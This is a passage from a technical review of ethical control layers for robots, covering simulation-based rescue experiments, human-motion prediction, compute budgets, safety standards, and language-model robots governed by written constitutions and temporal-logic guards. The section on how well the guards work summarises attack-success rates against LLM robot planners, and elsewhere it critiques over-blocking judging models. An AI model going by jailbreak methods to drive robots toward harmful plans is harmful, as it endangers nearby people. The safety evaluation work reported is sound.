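Vanderelst and Winfield inferred the stand-in human's destination from its gaze. Their program measured the angle between the stand-in's gaze and the direction of each table, then chose the table with the smaller angle. The cue was reliable because they had programmed both robots to turn their heads towards their current goals. Bremner and colleagues used the direction of travel instead.

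The gaze measurement needs to be more precise when objects in the room are closer together. Suppose a person faces two tables from 2.5 metres away, midway between them. If the tables are 2 metres apart, the person can look up to 22 degrees too far towards the wrong table before the program misjudges their destination, but that margin falls to about 6 degrees if the tables are half a metre apart. If the person is heading for a door that is not on the program's list of objects, the program will still choose a table, and the robot may set off on a needless rescue.

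Winfield and colleagues assumed that the stand-in e-pucks would keep their current heading and speed. In a later experiment, Blum and colleagues had one robot cross a narrow corridor among five others. Their model was better because their simulation ran exactly the same control code as the real robots, but no equivalent code exists for simulating a pedestrian.

Assuming that people will keep a constant velocity predicts their movement about as well as leading machine-learning models do on standard tests, according to earlier evidence cited by Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. In a study with 80 participants, they compared five ways of treating people, using one robot in Michigan and another in Toulouse. Pairs of participants carried blocks between small tables and built towers while the robot drove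 among them. In the simplest condition, the robot took no account of people. In the other four, its program assumed that they would stand still, assumed that they would keep a constant velocity, predicted their paths with a neural network, or assumed that they would cooperate to avoid a collision.

Researchers usually judge such predictions by average displacement error:

ADE = (1/*T*) × the sum of |predicted position − actual position| over *T* time steps

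Stratton and colleagues found that this number did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. It would also be a poor guide for an ethical layer, because it does not show the direction of the error. Suppose a person will end up 0.8 metres from a hazard, and the program counts anything within 1 metre as dangerous. Predictions of 0.4 and 1.2 metres are both wrong by 0.4 metres, but only the first leads to a rescue.

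In Stratton and colleagues' study, participants often failed to cooperate with the robot even when it made room for them, and the model based on cooperation did no better than the simpler ones. An ethical robot depends heavily on cooperation, since blocking someone's path works only if they stop. The researchers assumed that their robot always had everyone's exact position, so relying on onboard sensors would make the task harder.

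Prediction is even harder when the other party is also predicting. Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment* describes two robots that approached each other, each simulating what the other would do. They sometimes both moved aside in the same direction, as people do when they meet on a pavement. A person guessing a rescue robot's next move could cause the same problem.

### The simulation budget

The e-puck's small Linux board could not run the Stage simulator, so Winfield and colleagues ran it on a laptop connected to the robot over WiFi. They put the program that chose the robot's actions on the same laptop to reduce network traffic and delays. The robot carried out each action with its own control loop, which ran ten times a second.

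The number of candidate actions that the laptop could test for each decision is:

*n* = *s* × *c* / *h*

Here *s* is the speed of the simulator compared with real time, *c* is the time available for each decision, and *h* is how far ahead each simulation looks. Stage ran about 600 times faster than real time, so the half second available for each decision gave 300 seconds of simulated time. With a look-ahead of 10 seconds, the laptop could test 30 actions, the same as the number of points on the robot's grid.

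In those 10 seconds, a stand-in human moved 0.7 metres and the ethical robot at most 1 metre. The paper gives a top speed of 1.0 metres per second, but at that speed the robot would have covered 10 metres. Blum and colleagues put the e-puck's top speed at about 0.1 metres per second, which fits these distances.

The budget shrinks quickly under other conditions:

| Simulator speed | Time per decision | Look-ahead | Actions tested |
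|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × real time | 0.5 s | 10 s | 30 |
| 600 × real time | 0.5 s | 20 s | 15 |
| 600 × real time | 0.1 s | 10 s | 6 |
| 60 × real time | 0.5 s | 10 s | 3 |
| 60 × real time | 0.5 s | 20 s | 1 |

A simulator could easily be ten times slower if it had to model a walking humanoid's joints and balance instead of a small wheeled robot. If the layer could test only three actions, it could compare standing still, carrying on and moving to a single blocking point.

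Planning several moves ahead takes even more computation. If the robot can choose among 30 actions at each of two steps, it has 900 sequences to test. With only 30 simulations, it can consider just five options at each step. This is why the e-puck program looked only one action ahead.

Blum and colleagues saved simulation time in two ways. Their program ignored destinations and robots outside an "attention area" around the one robot that used simulation. It also adjusted the look-ahead for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If a simulation ended safely, the next one for that action looked 50 per cent further ahead. If it found danger, the program shortened the look-ahead by 20 per cent and ran the simulation again at once. The real robot averaged about nine simulations per decision.

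The second method could cause problems in a rescue. If an action leads to danger after 9 seconds, a 10-second simulation detects the danger but the 8-second repeat does not, so the action passes as safe. That is reasonable for a robot that only has to avoid collisions, because it can still turn aside later, but a robot that has to reach someone else may need all of that time. However, as Blum and colleagues point out, almost every action leads to danger eventually, so a robot that looked far enough ahead would find no safe action.

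The NAO experiments avoided most of this computation by extending each robot's path as a straight line and calculating where the two would stop. The robot standing in for a human walked at 3 centimetres per second, so it needed 67 seconds to cover 2 metres. To simulate five actions that far ahead every second, a program like Stage would have to run more than 330 times faster than real time.

The laptop is probably the easiest piece of outside equipment to replace. The one in the corridor experiment had a 1.6 GHz processor and 12 GB of memory, whereas Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, has 128 GB. Candidate actions are also easy to simulate in parallel because the simulations are independent. Running eight at once at the original speed would raise the limit from 30 actions to 240. The replacement would also have to track people, which the e-puck's laptop did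 not have to do.

### How quickly the layer has to answer

The e-puck layer made about two decisions per second, twice as many as the NAO layer. Between decisions, an e-puck standing in for a person moved 3.5 centimetres, but a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, a typical adult pace, would cover 70 centimetres. To limit the person's movement between decisions to 3.5 centimetres, a layer would have to make 40 decisions per second. A simulator as fast as Stage could then simulate 15 seconds per decision, enough to look 3 seconds ahead for each of five actions.

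A robot may not need such frequent decisions, but each delay reduces the distance from which it can help. Suppose a person is 3 metres from a hazard and walking straight towards it. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and has to reach the edge of the hazard first. The following figures leave out the time the robot needs to accelerate and turn.

| Delay before the robot starts | Distance the person has walked | Farthest starting point for the robot |
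|---|---|---|
| none | 0 m | 2.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 0.1 m |

The delay can be up to two cycles. If the person turns towards the hazard just after the layer has read its sensors, the change first appears in the next cycle's data, and the layer may need that whole cycle to calculate its response. A layer that decides once per second could therefore be 2 seconds late, and by then the rescue in this example is almost hopeless.

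The NAO would fail even without a delay. At its top speed of 8 centimetres per second, it would have to start within 17 centimetres of the blocking point. In the trials, the stand-in human would have taken 100 seconds to walk the same 3 metres, long enough for the ethical robot to walk 8 metres, more than twice the length of the arena.

A rescue at normal walking speed therefore needs faster robots and faster decisions, but not necessarily a longer look-ahead. *HumAIN*'s model plans about 3 seconds ahead from about 1.5 seconds of observation. A pedestrian walks 4.2 metres in 3 seconds, so that look-ahead would be enough for the example. But if the robot needs 1.5 seconds of observation to notice that the person has changed direction, the person will have walked 2.1 metres by then.

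### When the robot does not move as predicted

The reality gap is the difference between what a robot's simulation predicts and what happens physically. Blum and colleagues measured it by letting six e-pucks drive for 489 seconds and comparing their paths with simulated ones. The error grew with the length of the prediction. Most of it probably came from the tracking system rather than the simulator. Someone had placed the system's calibration plate by hand, which left its map of the arena rotated by about 3 degrees, enough to move the end point of a 3-metre path by 16 centimetres.

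The corridor experiment shows how much such errors can matter. Blum and colleagues counted the robot as unsafe whenever another robot was within 22 centimetres. The robot that used prediction was unsafe 0.3 per cent of the time when the whole experiment ran in simulation, but 2.0 per cent of the time with real robots. A robot that only reacted to nearby obstacles was unsafe 22 per cent of the time in simulation and 25 per cent with real robots. Prediction still made the real robot much safer, though not as safe as the simulation suggested.

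The simulator's model of the infrared sensors also had a fault that sometimes left simulated robots stuck against walls. Blum and colleagues discarded the 10 to 20 per cent of simulation-only experiments in which this happened. The fault hardly mattered on the real robots, because small irregularities in movement and measurement kept them from getting stuck.

All these systems cope with the reality gap mainly by replanning. At each decision, the program replaces its old predictions with new ones based on the latest measurements. Errors shrink as the robots approach each other because each prediction covers a shorter period. In the NAO trials, replanning let the ethical robot stop the stand-in human despite errors in the predicted walking times. Replanning helps less when the person is fast, since the first prediction may take up most of the available time.

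Safety margins compensate for some of the remaining error. Bremner and colleagues' extra half metre, for instance, would cover the 16-centimetre shift. But wider margins make the robot interrupt more people who were never in danger.

Falls need a different solution because the NAO program models the robot as a point moving along a line and therefore never simulates a fall. The rule favouring shorter walks in an emergency makes falls less likely but doesn't predict them. If the robot falls, a program that models it as still walking will predict that it arrives on time. A tilt sensor could correct this by signalling to the layer that the robot can no longer move. The layer could then select an action that doesn't require walking, such as shouting a warning, if the candidate actions include one.

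### Late answers and untested software

In Winfield and colleagues' general design, the simulation runs alongside the robot's main control loop. If the simulation stops, the robot loses its ethical rules but otherwise works normally. The e-puck set-up was more fragile because the program that chose the robot's actions ran on the laptop. A lost WiFi connection would have cut the robot off from new decisions, and Winfield and colleagues describe no fallback.

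A late answer can be worse than none because it still looks valid. If the layer sends a blocking point that it calculated 2 seconds ago, a walking person may already have passed it. *Beyond the Control Equations* (Chur, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple safeguard in existing robot software, where the controller checks the age of the last speed command and stops the robot if the command is too old. An ethical layer could put a similar time limit on its choices, but stopping would abandon a rescue already under way. It might be safer to keep the robot moving towards its last blocking point for a moment while the layer recalculates, and to stop it only if no new answer arrives.

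Few developers seem to plan for slow calculations. Chur and colleagues examined 184 controllers in 141 open-source projects that use ROS. Twenty-one used model predictive control, which, like an ethical layer with a simulation, predicts the results of possible actions before choosing one. Only one of the 21 limited how long the calculation could take, and the others relied on it finishing in time.

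Testing was also sparse. Chur and colleagues found signs of testing in 90 projects (64 per cent). Most of these had files for running the robot in a simulator, where developers generally judged its behaviour by eye. About 18 per cent of all projects had automated tests of the code, which mostly checked settings, invalid inputs and whether the software loaded. None of these tests checked how a controller's output changed over time, and no project used model checking or runtime monitoring.

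These figures may not apply to commercial robots, and some developers may have tested their robots without leaving a trace in the code. The figures still matter for ethical layers, because researchers build prototypes on software of this kind. The layer's simulation assumes that the controller behaves as designed, but if a busy processor makes the control loop run irregularly, the robot may turn late or overshoot.

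### Safety and transparency standards

A company that sold a robot with an ethical layer would also have to consider general robot standards. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots, including mobile servants, and requires manufacturers to identify hazards and reduce the risks. Blum and colleagues describe common methods for this, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail. They argue that designers cannot foresee every hazard when people move around freely, and they propose that the robot use simulation to detect hazards while it operates.

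Given the reality gap, a manufacturer could hardly rely on simulation alone. The robot would still need conventional protection, and Blum and colleagues list low speed, lights or alarms, and sensors that stop the robot when someone is close. Some of these measures would interfere with a rescue. At half a metre per second, the robot in the earlier example could help only from about 1 metre away, even with no delay. An automatic stop would prevent the deliberate collision in Winfield's original thought experiment, and might halt the robot before it had blocked the person's path. The designer would have to decide whether the ethical layer could ever override the stop. If it could, every error in the layer's predictions would be a safety problem.

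ISO 21448 addresses hazards in road vehicles that arise even when nothing has broken, as when a sensor misreads a scene or the vehicle wrongly predicts where a pedestrian is going. An ethical layer on a care robot would need a similar analysis, because its most likely failures are poor predictions by hardware and software that work as designed.

The main standard on transparency, IEEE 7001-2021, was still a draft when Bremner and colleagues described their robot. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. The robot's log would mainly serve investigators. For users, the higher levels require the robot to explain what it has just done, or what it would do in a given situation. A layer with a simulation is well suited to the second kind of explanation, because it could simulate the situation the user describes and report which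 action it would choose.

A log that records everyone's position also creates a privacy problem. In the NAO arena, the log contained only the movements of two robots, but in a home it would show where the residents had been and when.

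## Written rules for robots driven by language models

The ethical layer on the NAO robots compared at most five destinations. A robot that gets its tasks from a language model, a program that generates text, has no such short list. The model can break a request such as cleaning the kitchen into steps, or propose tasks based on what the robot's camera shows. In *AutoRT* (2024), Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues report that robots working this way at Google DeepMind collected data on more than 6,650 different instructions. Nobody could have written a severity number or a causal model for each instruction in advance.

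The rules can now also be written in ordinary English, because a language model accepts them as part of its prompt, the text it works from. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. That obstacle has gone, but a model may still apply an English rule in a way its writer did not intend.

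Developers have applied written rules mainly by asking a language model whether an instruction breaks them, or by having a model translate them into logical formulas that ordinary software then enforces. Both methods check a description of what the robot is about to do, but not the movements themselves. Those movements may come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion.

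### The AutoRT constitution

AutoRT's purpose was to collect training data, so its robots had to find their own tasks. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings. The developers put a "robot constitution", a list of written rules, into the prompts. Each attempt went through four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the scene in front of the robot and lists some of the objects.
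2. A language model reads this description and the constitution, and proposes tasks.
3. A second prompt, which also contains the constitution, has a language model assign each task to one of the robot's control methods or reject it with a reason.
4. The program picks an accepted task at random, and the robot attempts it under a fixed grasping program, a vision-language-action model or a person's remote control.

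The constitution begins with a version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues removed the clause against allowing harm through inaction because the robots could do so little. They also ranked the robot's own safety above obedience, since people might ask for tasks that would damage the robot. Other rules exclude tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that require two arms or lifting anything heavier than a book. A robot following these rules could not step into the path of someone walking towards a hole, because that task involves a person.

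Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks by hand and judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter in the third step rejected 17 of the 31 and passed the other 14, which human operators then refused to carry out. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks only from 88 to 93 per cent.

The constitution made a much larger difference in five scenes that the team filled with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without any rules, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were acceptable, compared with 35 of 50 when the proposal prompt included the constitution. The filter then removed 10 of the 15 unacceptable tasks, but also 10 acceptable ones.

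When the team prompted for unsafe tasks, the same filter caught 34 of 36. It probably did better because the violations were blatant. The 15 bad tasks in the other test came from a model that already had the rules, so they were more likely to be cases that such a model misjudges. A second check by a similar model adds less protection than its score on obvious violations suggests.

Ahn and colleagues say that a prompt cannot guarantee that a language model follows the rules in it, and they used other safeguards alongside the constitution. The robots paused if the force on a joint was too high, and each had an emergency stop button. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, and someone kept the robots in sight unless barriers enclosed their workspace. The 77,000 attempts therefore provide little evidence of how safe the robots would have been with only the written rules.

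### Generating a constitution

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generated their rules instead of writing them by hand. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene hazardous, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad instructions. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

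This method produces thousands of narrow rules, many of which overlap. A step called auto-merging adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. Another step, auto-amending, prompts a language model for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then adds a qualification to the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because the surgery injures the patient. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm.

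GenEth also refined its principle through difficult cases, but an ethicist judged each one. Here a language model supplies both the difficult case and the solution, so a mistaken moral assumption can enter the rules unnoticed. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before use. Their highest-scoring constitution has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so this is less practical than reviewing a page of rules.

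### Agreement with human judgement

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. Its questions come from the altered pictures, everyday photographs, hospital reports of injuries in the United States, and dilemmas, some from science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 items as desirable or undesirable. A model must answer whether an instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the percentage of answers that match the human labels.

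The team also repeated the test after telling the model to reverse its own sense of good and bad, but to keep following any constitution. This condition measures how much guidance the written rules provide when the model's own judgement is unreliable. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Judgement reversed | Average |
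|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result, the 84.3 per cent in the last row, is an average over two very different conditions. In normal use, the longest constitution scored only 4.1 points higher than no constitution, and slightly lower than two lines about a good person. Part of the 4.1 points may come from the wording of the question, since Sermanet and colleagues consider "undesirable" more ambiguous than "violates the constitution". The 84.3 per cent is also the best result among 339 constitutions, so it would probably fall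 a little on new questions.

Long constitutions helped much more when the model's judgement was reversed. The meaning of a rule to act like a good person depends on the model's idea of goodness, but a rule against leaving a fenced area means the same whether the model's values are good or bad. Amending the rules did not always help. Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent.

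A percentage of correct answers also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 instructions a day, of which 10 are undesirable, and the judging model misjudges 12 per cent of both the undesirable and the harmless ones. The model would let about one undesirable instruction through and block about 119 harmless ones each day, so the owner might well switch it off.

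Sermanet and colleagues ran the judging model in a video call. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and rejected the cut when a hand was under the knife instead. On another occasion, it raised a false alarm and forbade cutting the banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

They recommend running the check in a separate, protected "safety brain" between the robot's main model and its motors, much like a governor. They did not build this module, but they tested a second model on unsafe commands for seven driving situations. Several set-ups caught all seven, including one without a constitution, while others caught only five. The test included no safe commands, so a model that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

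### Danger in images and video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 generated images that are each paired with a rule. Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the team dropped items on which the labellers disagreed too much, so the scores measure performance on fairly clear cases.

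GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models at the time of the tests in September 2025, correctly named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did much worse at predicting the effects of an action, which is the ability an ethical layer mainly depends on. The top scores were 74 per cent for predicting how the action would change the risk and 66 per cent for predicting how severe the likely injury would be afterwards.

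Video was harder than text for every family of models, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. In another test, the models had to name the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person at normal walking speed to cover about a metre. Smaller and faster models, which would suit a robot's own computer better, generally scored lower.

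The images tested rules about a robot's physical limits. One rule allows a robot to lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model has to point to the objects the robot may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 per cent of answers included at least one forbidden object.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about physical scenes, on 200 further images with rules. It learned to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. Its violation rate fell below those of all the other models. However, the training and test images came from the same generation process, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

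Newer models and tests have appeared since then. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, cites a separate technical report called *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Evaluations*, dated 29 July 2026, the day before Google DeepMind announced the model. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites the company's overview of a newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Researchers also test general-purpose models as robot controllers. *Inspect Robots* (2026) lists two such evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026.

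Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following do not show whether a model understands a hazard and can respond safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence. The sequence tasks require the kind of looking ahead that the e-puck program lacked.

### From a sentence to a rejected plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, in which a language model writes formulas in linear temporal logic, the language used to verify the NAO module. Conventional software, rather than a model, then checks each plan against the formulas. An earlier system, described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), also enforced such formulas on a robot with a language-model planner. Ravichandran and colleagues note that such methods usually require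 people to list the constraints by hand, whereas RoboGuard generates them for each scene.

One of their simulated tests shows how the rule "do not harm anyone" blocks a plan:

1. **Map.** The robot's map consists of regions where it can drive and objects linked to those regions. It shows a person at a region called *sidewalk_2*.
2. **Formula.** The guard's language model receives the map, the rule and a list of the robot's commands. It reasons that driving to this region could cause a collision, and writes □¬goto(*sidewalk_2*), meaning that the robot must never execute the command to go there.
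3. **Plan.** A different language model, the planner, proposes to go to *sidewalk_2* and then inspect a road sign, a lamp post and a bench.
4. **Check.** Software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads the plan. This one needs only two states, "allowed" and "violated". The first command in the plan moves it to "violated", where it stays, so the guard rejects the plan.

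The guard's language model never receives the user's request, so a misleading request cannot directly influence the formulas. The guard also updates the formulas as the map changes. In one demonstration on a real robot, the map was empty at first and the guard let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, the guard added a formula that kept the robot from driving to them.

With several rules, the guard joins all the formulas into one:

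*φ*(safe) = *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂ ∧ … ∧ *φ*ₙ

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard's output always satisfies *φ*(safe), whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not show that the formulas express what the rules mean. In the example, the formula restricts a command, not the robot's position. The robot takes the shortest route to its destination, so a trip to another region could still take it through *sidewalk_2*. Its ordinary collision avoidance would then have to protect the person.

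Another formula from the same test does not match its explanation. The language model reasoned that the robot may drive on a road but must not block it, and must therefore leave eventually. It wrote:

□(goto(*road_1*) → ◇¬goto(*road_1*))

The second half of the formula becomes true as soon as the robot executes any other command, even if it is still standing on the road. A robot that drove onto the road and then stopped to answer a question would satisfy the formula while blocking traffic. The NAO manuscript had similar mismatches between formulas and explanations, but a reader could find them before anyone used the robot, whereas RoboGuard writes new formulas while the robot is working.

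For some rules, linear temporal logic is too coarse. Ravichandran and colleagues mention cases in which the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe signal temporal logic, which handles measured quantities and time limits. With *d* for the robot's distance from a person in metres, a rule to stay at least 1 metre away for the next minute would be:

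□[0, 60] (*d* ≥ 1)

The logic also gives a number for how well the robot complies, in this case the smallest value of *d* − 1 during the minute. If the robot's closest approach is 0.7 metres, the number is −0.3, however far away it stays the rest of the time. A safe distance at one moment therefore cannot make up for a dangerous one at another, as it could if the values were added together.

### How well the guards work

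Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly with attacks meant to make the planner produce harmful plans. In simulation, the most effective attack succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time without the guard and 2.3 per cent with it. The success rate rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker had full access to the guard's internal state. In both conditions, the robot completed all the safe tasks, such as finding a chair or checking whether a door was closed.

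They then used a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The same method succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when the guard was off and with none when it was on, and the robot again completed ten safe tasks. This is a good result for a small test. Even 35 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8 per cent, and these trials were only five wordings of each of seven requests. Ten safe tasks are also too few to show that the guard rarely blocks harmless plans.

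The failures in simulation came from missing or wrong formulas. For instance, the guard's language model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, 4.3 per cent of the harmful attempts succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8 per cent succeeded when it did not. The latter rate doubled to 25.7 per cent when the team also raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is.

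Even better planners still need a gate that checks their actions. *LEASH* (2026) combines such a gate with a written policy and reports results for several current models. Weaker models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, often proposed harmful actions and ignored the policy. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, had strong spatial understanding but also ignored the policy at times, and the gate let 13 of its unsafe actions through.

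### Comparison with hand-written ethical layers

| | Hand-written layer, as on the NAO | Constitution with a judging model | Temporal-logic guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations it can handle | Those the designers modelled | Any that text or images can describe | Any that the robot's map and commands can express |
| What developers can prove | The choice follows the rules, given the predictions | Nothing about a particular verdict | The output satisfies the generated formulas |
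| Where errors enter | Predictions and measurements | Scene description, and the model's reading of the rules | Map, and translation of rules into formulas |

The written rules cover far more situations than the NAO's planner, which could only block someone's path. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The judging model identifies the danger and the relevant rule, and outputs a suggestion to turn off the stove first. Nobody had to program a measure of fire risk or a list of possible remedies. This kind of suggestion could also become a new candidate action, although the tests measured only whether the model detected bad instructions.

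However, developers can no longer prove most of what they could before. A model checker could try every set of comparison results for two NAO actions, but nobody can list every sentence and image that a judging model might receive. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks are hard to interpret and often fail in unfamiliar settings. Developers can still search for inputs that make a network break a rule, but such a search cannot prove that there are none.

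Priorities between rules also become less clear. The AutoRT constitution ranks its three foundational rules, but a generated constitution with 128 rules leaves most conflicts to the judging model. RoboGuard requires every formula to hold at once, so a rule about privacy can block a plan just as a rule about injury can. In the published examples, the privacy rule forbids the robot from inspecting any person, which would stop it from checking on someone who had collapsed. For a disaster-response test, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule. Ranking the rules would have let the robot respect privacy except in an emergency.

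All three designs depend on perception. If a camera misses a child behind a sofa, the NAO's rules would have no distance to compare, the judging model would receive a description of an empty room, and RoboGuard would generate no formula to protect the child. A language model can also introduce errors by describing an object that isn't there.

Developers could combine the approaches by writing and checking a few formulas by hand for the worst harms and letting a language model add others for the scene. Because the guard joins formulas with "and", an added formula can rule out more plans but cannot permit one that the hand-written formulas forbid. A bad translation would therefore leave the fixed limits intact but make the robot less useful, and it could still do harm by ruling out the one plan that would have helped someone.

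## How far the work has been tested on real robots

AutoRT's robots attempted about 77,000 tasks under a written constitution, while the trials of hand-written ethical rules on real robots rarely ran to more than a few dozen. The totals are hard to compare, because the tests differ in how much of a real situation they include. Four levels of test help to sort them:

- *Simulation:* the program controls a simulated robot or judges descriptions of situations.
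- *Staged:* a real robot acts, but another robot, an actor or a script takes the part of any person involved.
- *Participant:* volunteers interact with a real robot in a laboratory.
- *Field:* the robot works outside the laboratory, among people who are not there for an experiment.

A simulation can be at least as informative as a field test because it can cover thousands of situations. A staged test can also include dangers that no volunteer should face.

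### The e-puck trials of 2014

Winfield and colleagues ran three sets of staged trials. In the baseline set, the ethical robot drove alone to a goal beyond the virtual hole, and it avoided the hole in every run. In the second set, a robot standing in for a human drove straight towards the hole, and the ethical robot rescued it in every run. The paper doesn't give the number of runs for either set.

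In a typical rescue, the ethical robot set off along its usual path. After about 4 seconds, the simulation predicted that the stand-in human would fall into the hole, and the ethical robot turned to intercept it. Less than 2 seconds later, the two robots nearly collided, which triggered the stand-in human's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole. The ethical robot then continued to its own goal. The whole run took about 15 seconds.

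In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield explains that the team added the trials with two stand-in humans because they wanted to report more than a robot that "works just fine". In the 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. In total, it saved 22 of the 66 stand-in humans, or a third.

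These rates are rough because they come from only 33 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run rate of saving at least one is about 41 to 73 per cent.

In the 14 failures, the robot had time to reach one of the two stand-in humans but kept switching between them. Winfield studied the videos and found that it started towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and changed direction. The program re-evaluated all the actions every half second, so nothing committed the robot to a rescue already under way. By the time it stopped switching, it could no longer reach either.

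Noise helped by breaking the tie. In some runs, the simulation predicted danger to one stand-in human before the other. The ethical robot then had at least half a second to head for that one before its next decision, which was sometimes enough to settle the choice. After the first rescue, the situation resembled the trials with a single stand-in human, and in three runs the robot still had time to reach the other one.

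If the program chose which stand-in human to rescue at random every half second, the robot would still dither, so the program would need to keep to its first choice. If the robot then rescued the chosen stand-in as reliably as it did in the trials with only one, it would save at least 33 of the 66 stand-ins.

### The NAO experiments of 2017

Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to test the order of priority among Asimov's laws. They used the same program throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the spoken command and which place was dangerous.

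| Experiment | Dangerous place | Stand-in human | Ethical robot's goal | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | stands still | B, its own goal | went to A |
| Obedience | B | stands still | B, by order | went to B |
| Human safety | A | walks to A | B, its own goal | blocked the stand-in human, then went to B |
| Human safety and obedience | A | walks to A | B, by order | blocked the stand-in human, then went to B |

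(In the account of the self-preservation experiment, the paper once gives B as the safe place. This is a slip for A.)

The paper shows the paths from five runs of the self-preservation experiment and presents the other experiments in the same format, which suggests 20 runs in all. Vanderelst and Winfield have published their data and code. In the human safety experiment, the ethical robot came closer to the dangerous place than the stand-in human did, which is good evidence that the program gave the stand-in human's safety priority over the robot's own.

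The other experiments are less revealing. Only the two rescues required the robot to make a prediction about someone else. In the obedience experiment, a robot without an ethical layer would also have walked to B, because its controller adopts an order as its new goal. This result is informative only when compared with the self-preservation experiment, in which the layer overrode the goal of going to B. Self-preservation requires no ethical reasoning, since an ordinary safety rule against entering dangerous places would also have kept the robot away from B.

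Neither these experiments nor the e-puck trials included runs with the ethical layer switched off while a stand-in human headed for danger. The stand-in human reacts to any robot that comes close, so an ordinary robot on an errand could cross its path and stop it by accident. The published rescues were probably not accidental, because the ethical robot clearly changed course, but without the comparison nobody can say how much the layer improved the outcome. Blum and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their corridor experiment, so they could say how much prediction improved safety.

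A tougher test would compare the simulation with a simple rule, such as "if someone moves towards the dangerous place, stand in front of it". That rule might work as well as the simulation in an arena with one known hazard and one person. The simulation should be more useful in a cluttered room, where the robot has to work out which of several positions it can reach in time.

### The five demonstrations of 2019

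Bremner and colleagues repeated the four experiments with their fixed order of rules. They then ran the rescue again with the extra rules on walking distance and waiting time. The paper describes one run of each, which they call representative of multiple trials with the same settings. This let them explain the robot's logs decision by decision, but single runs don't show how often a rescue failed.

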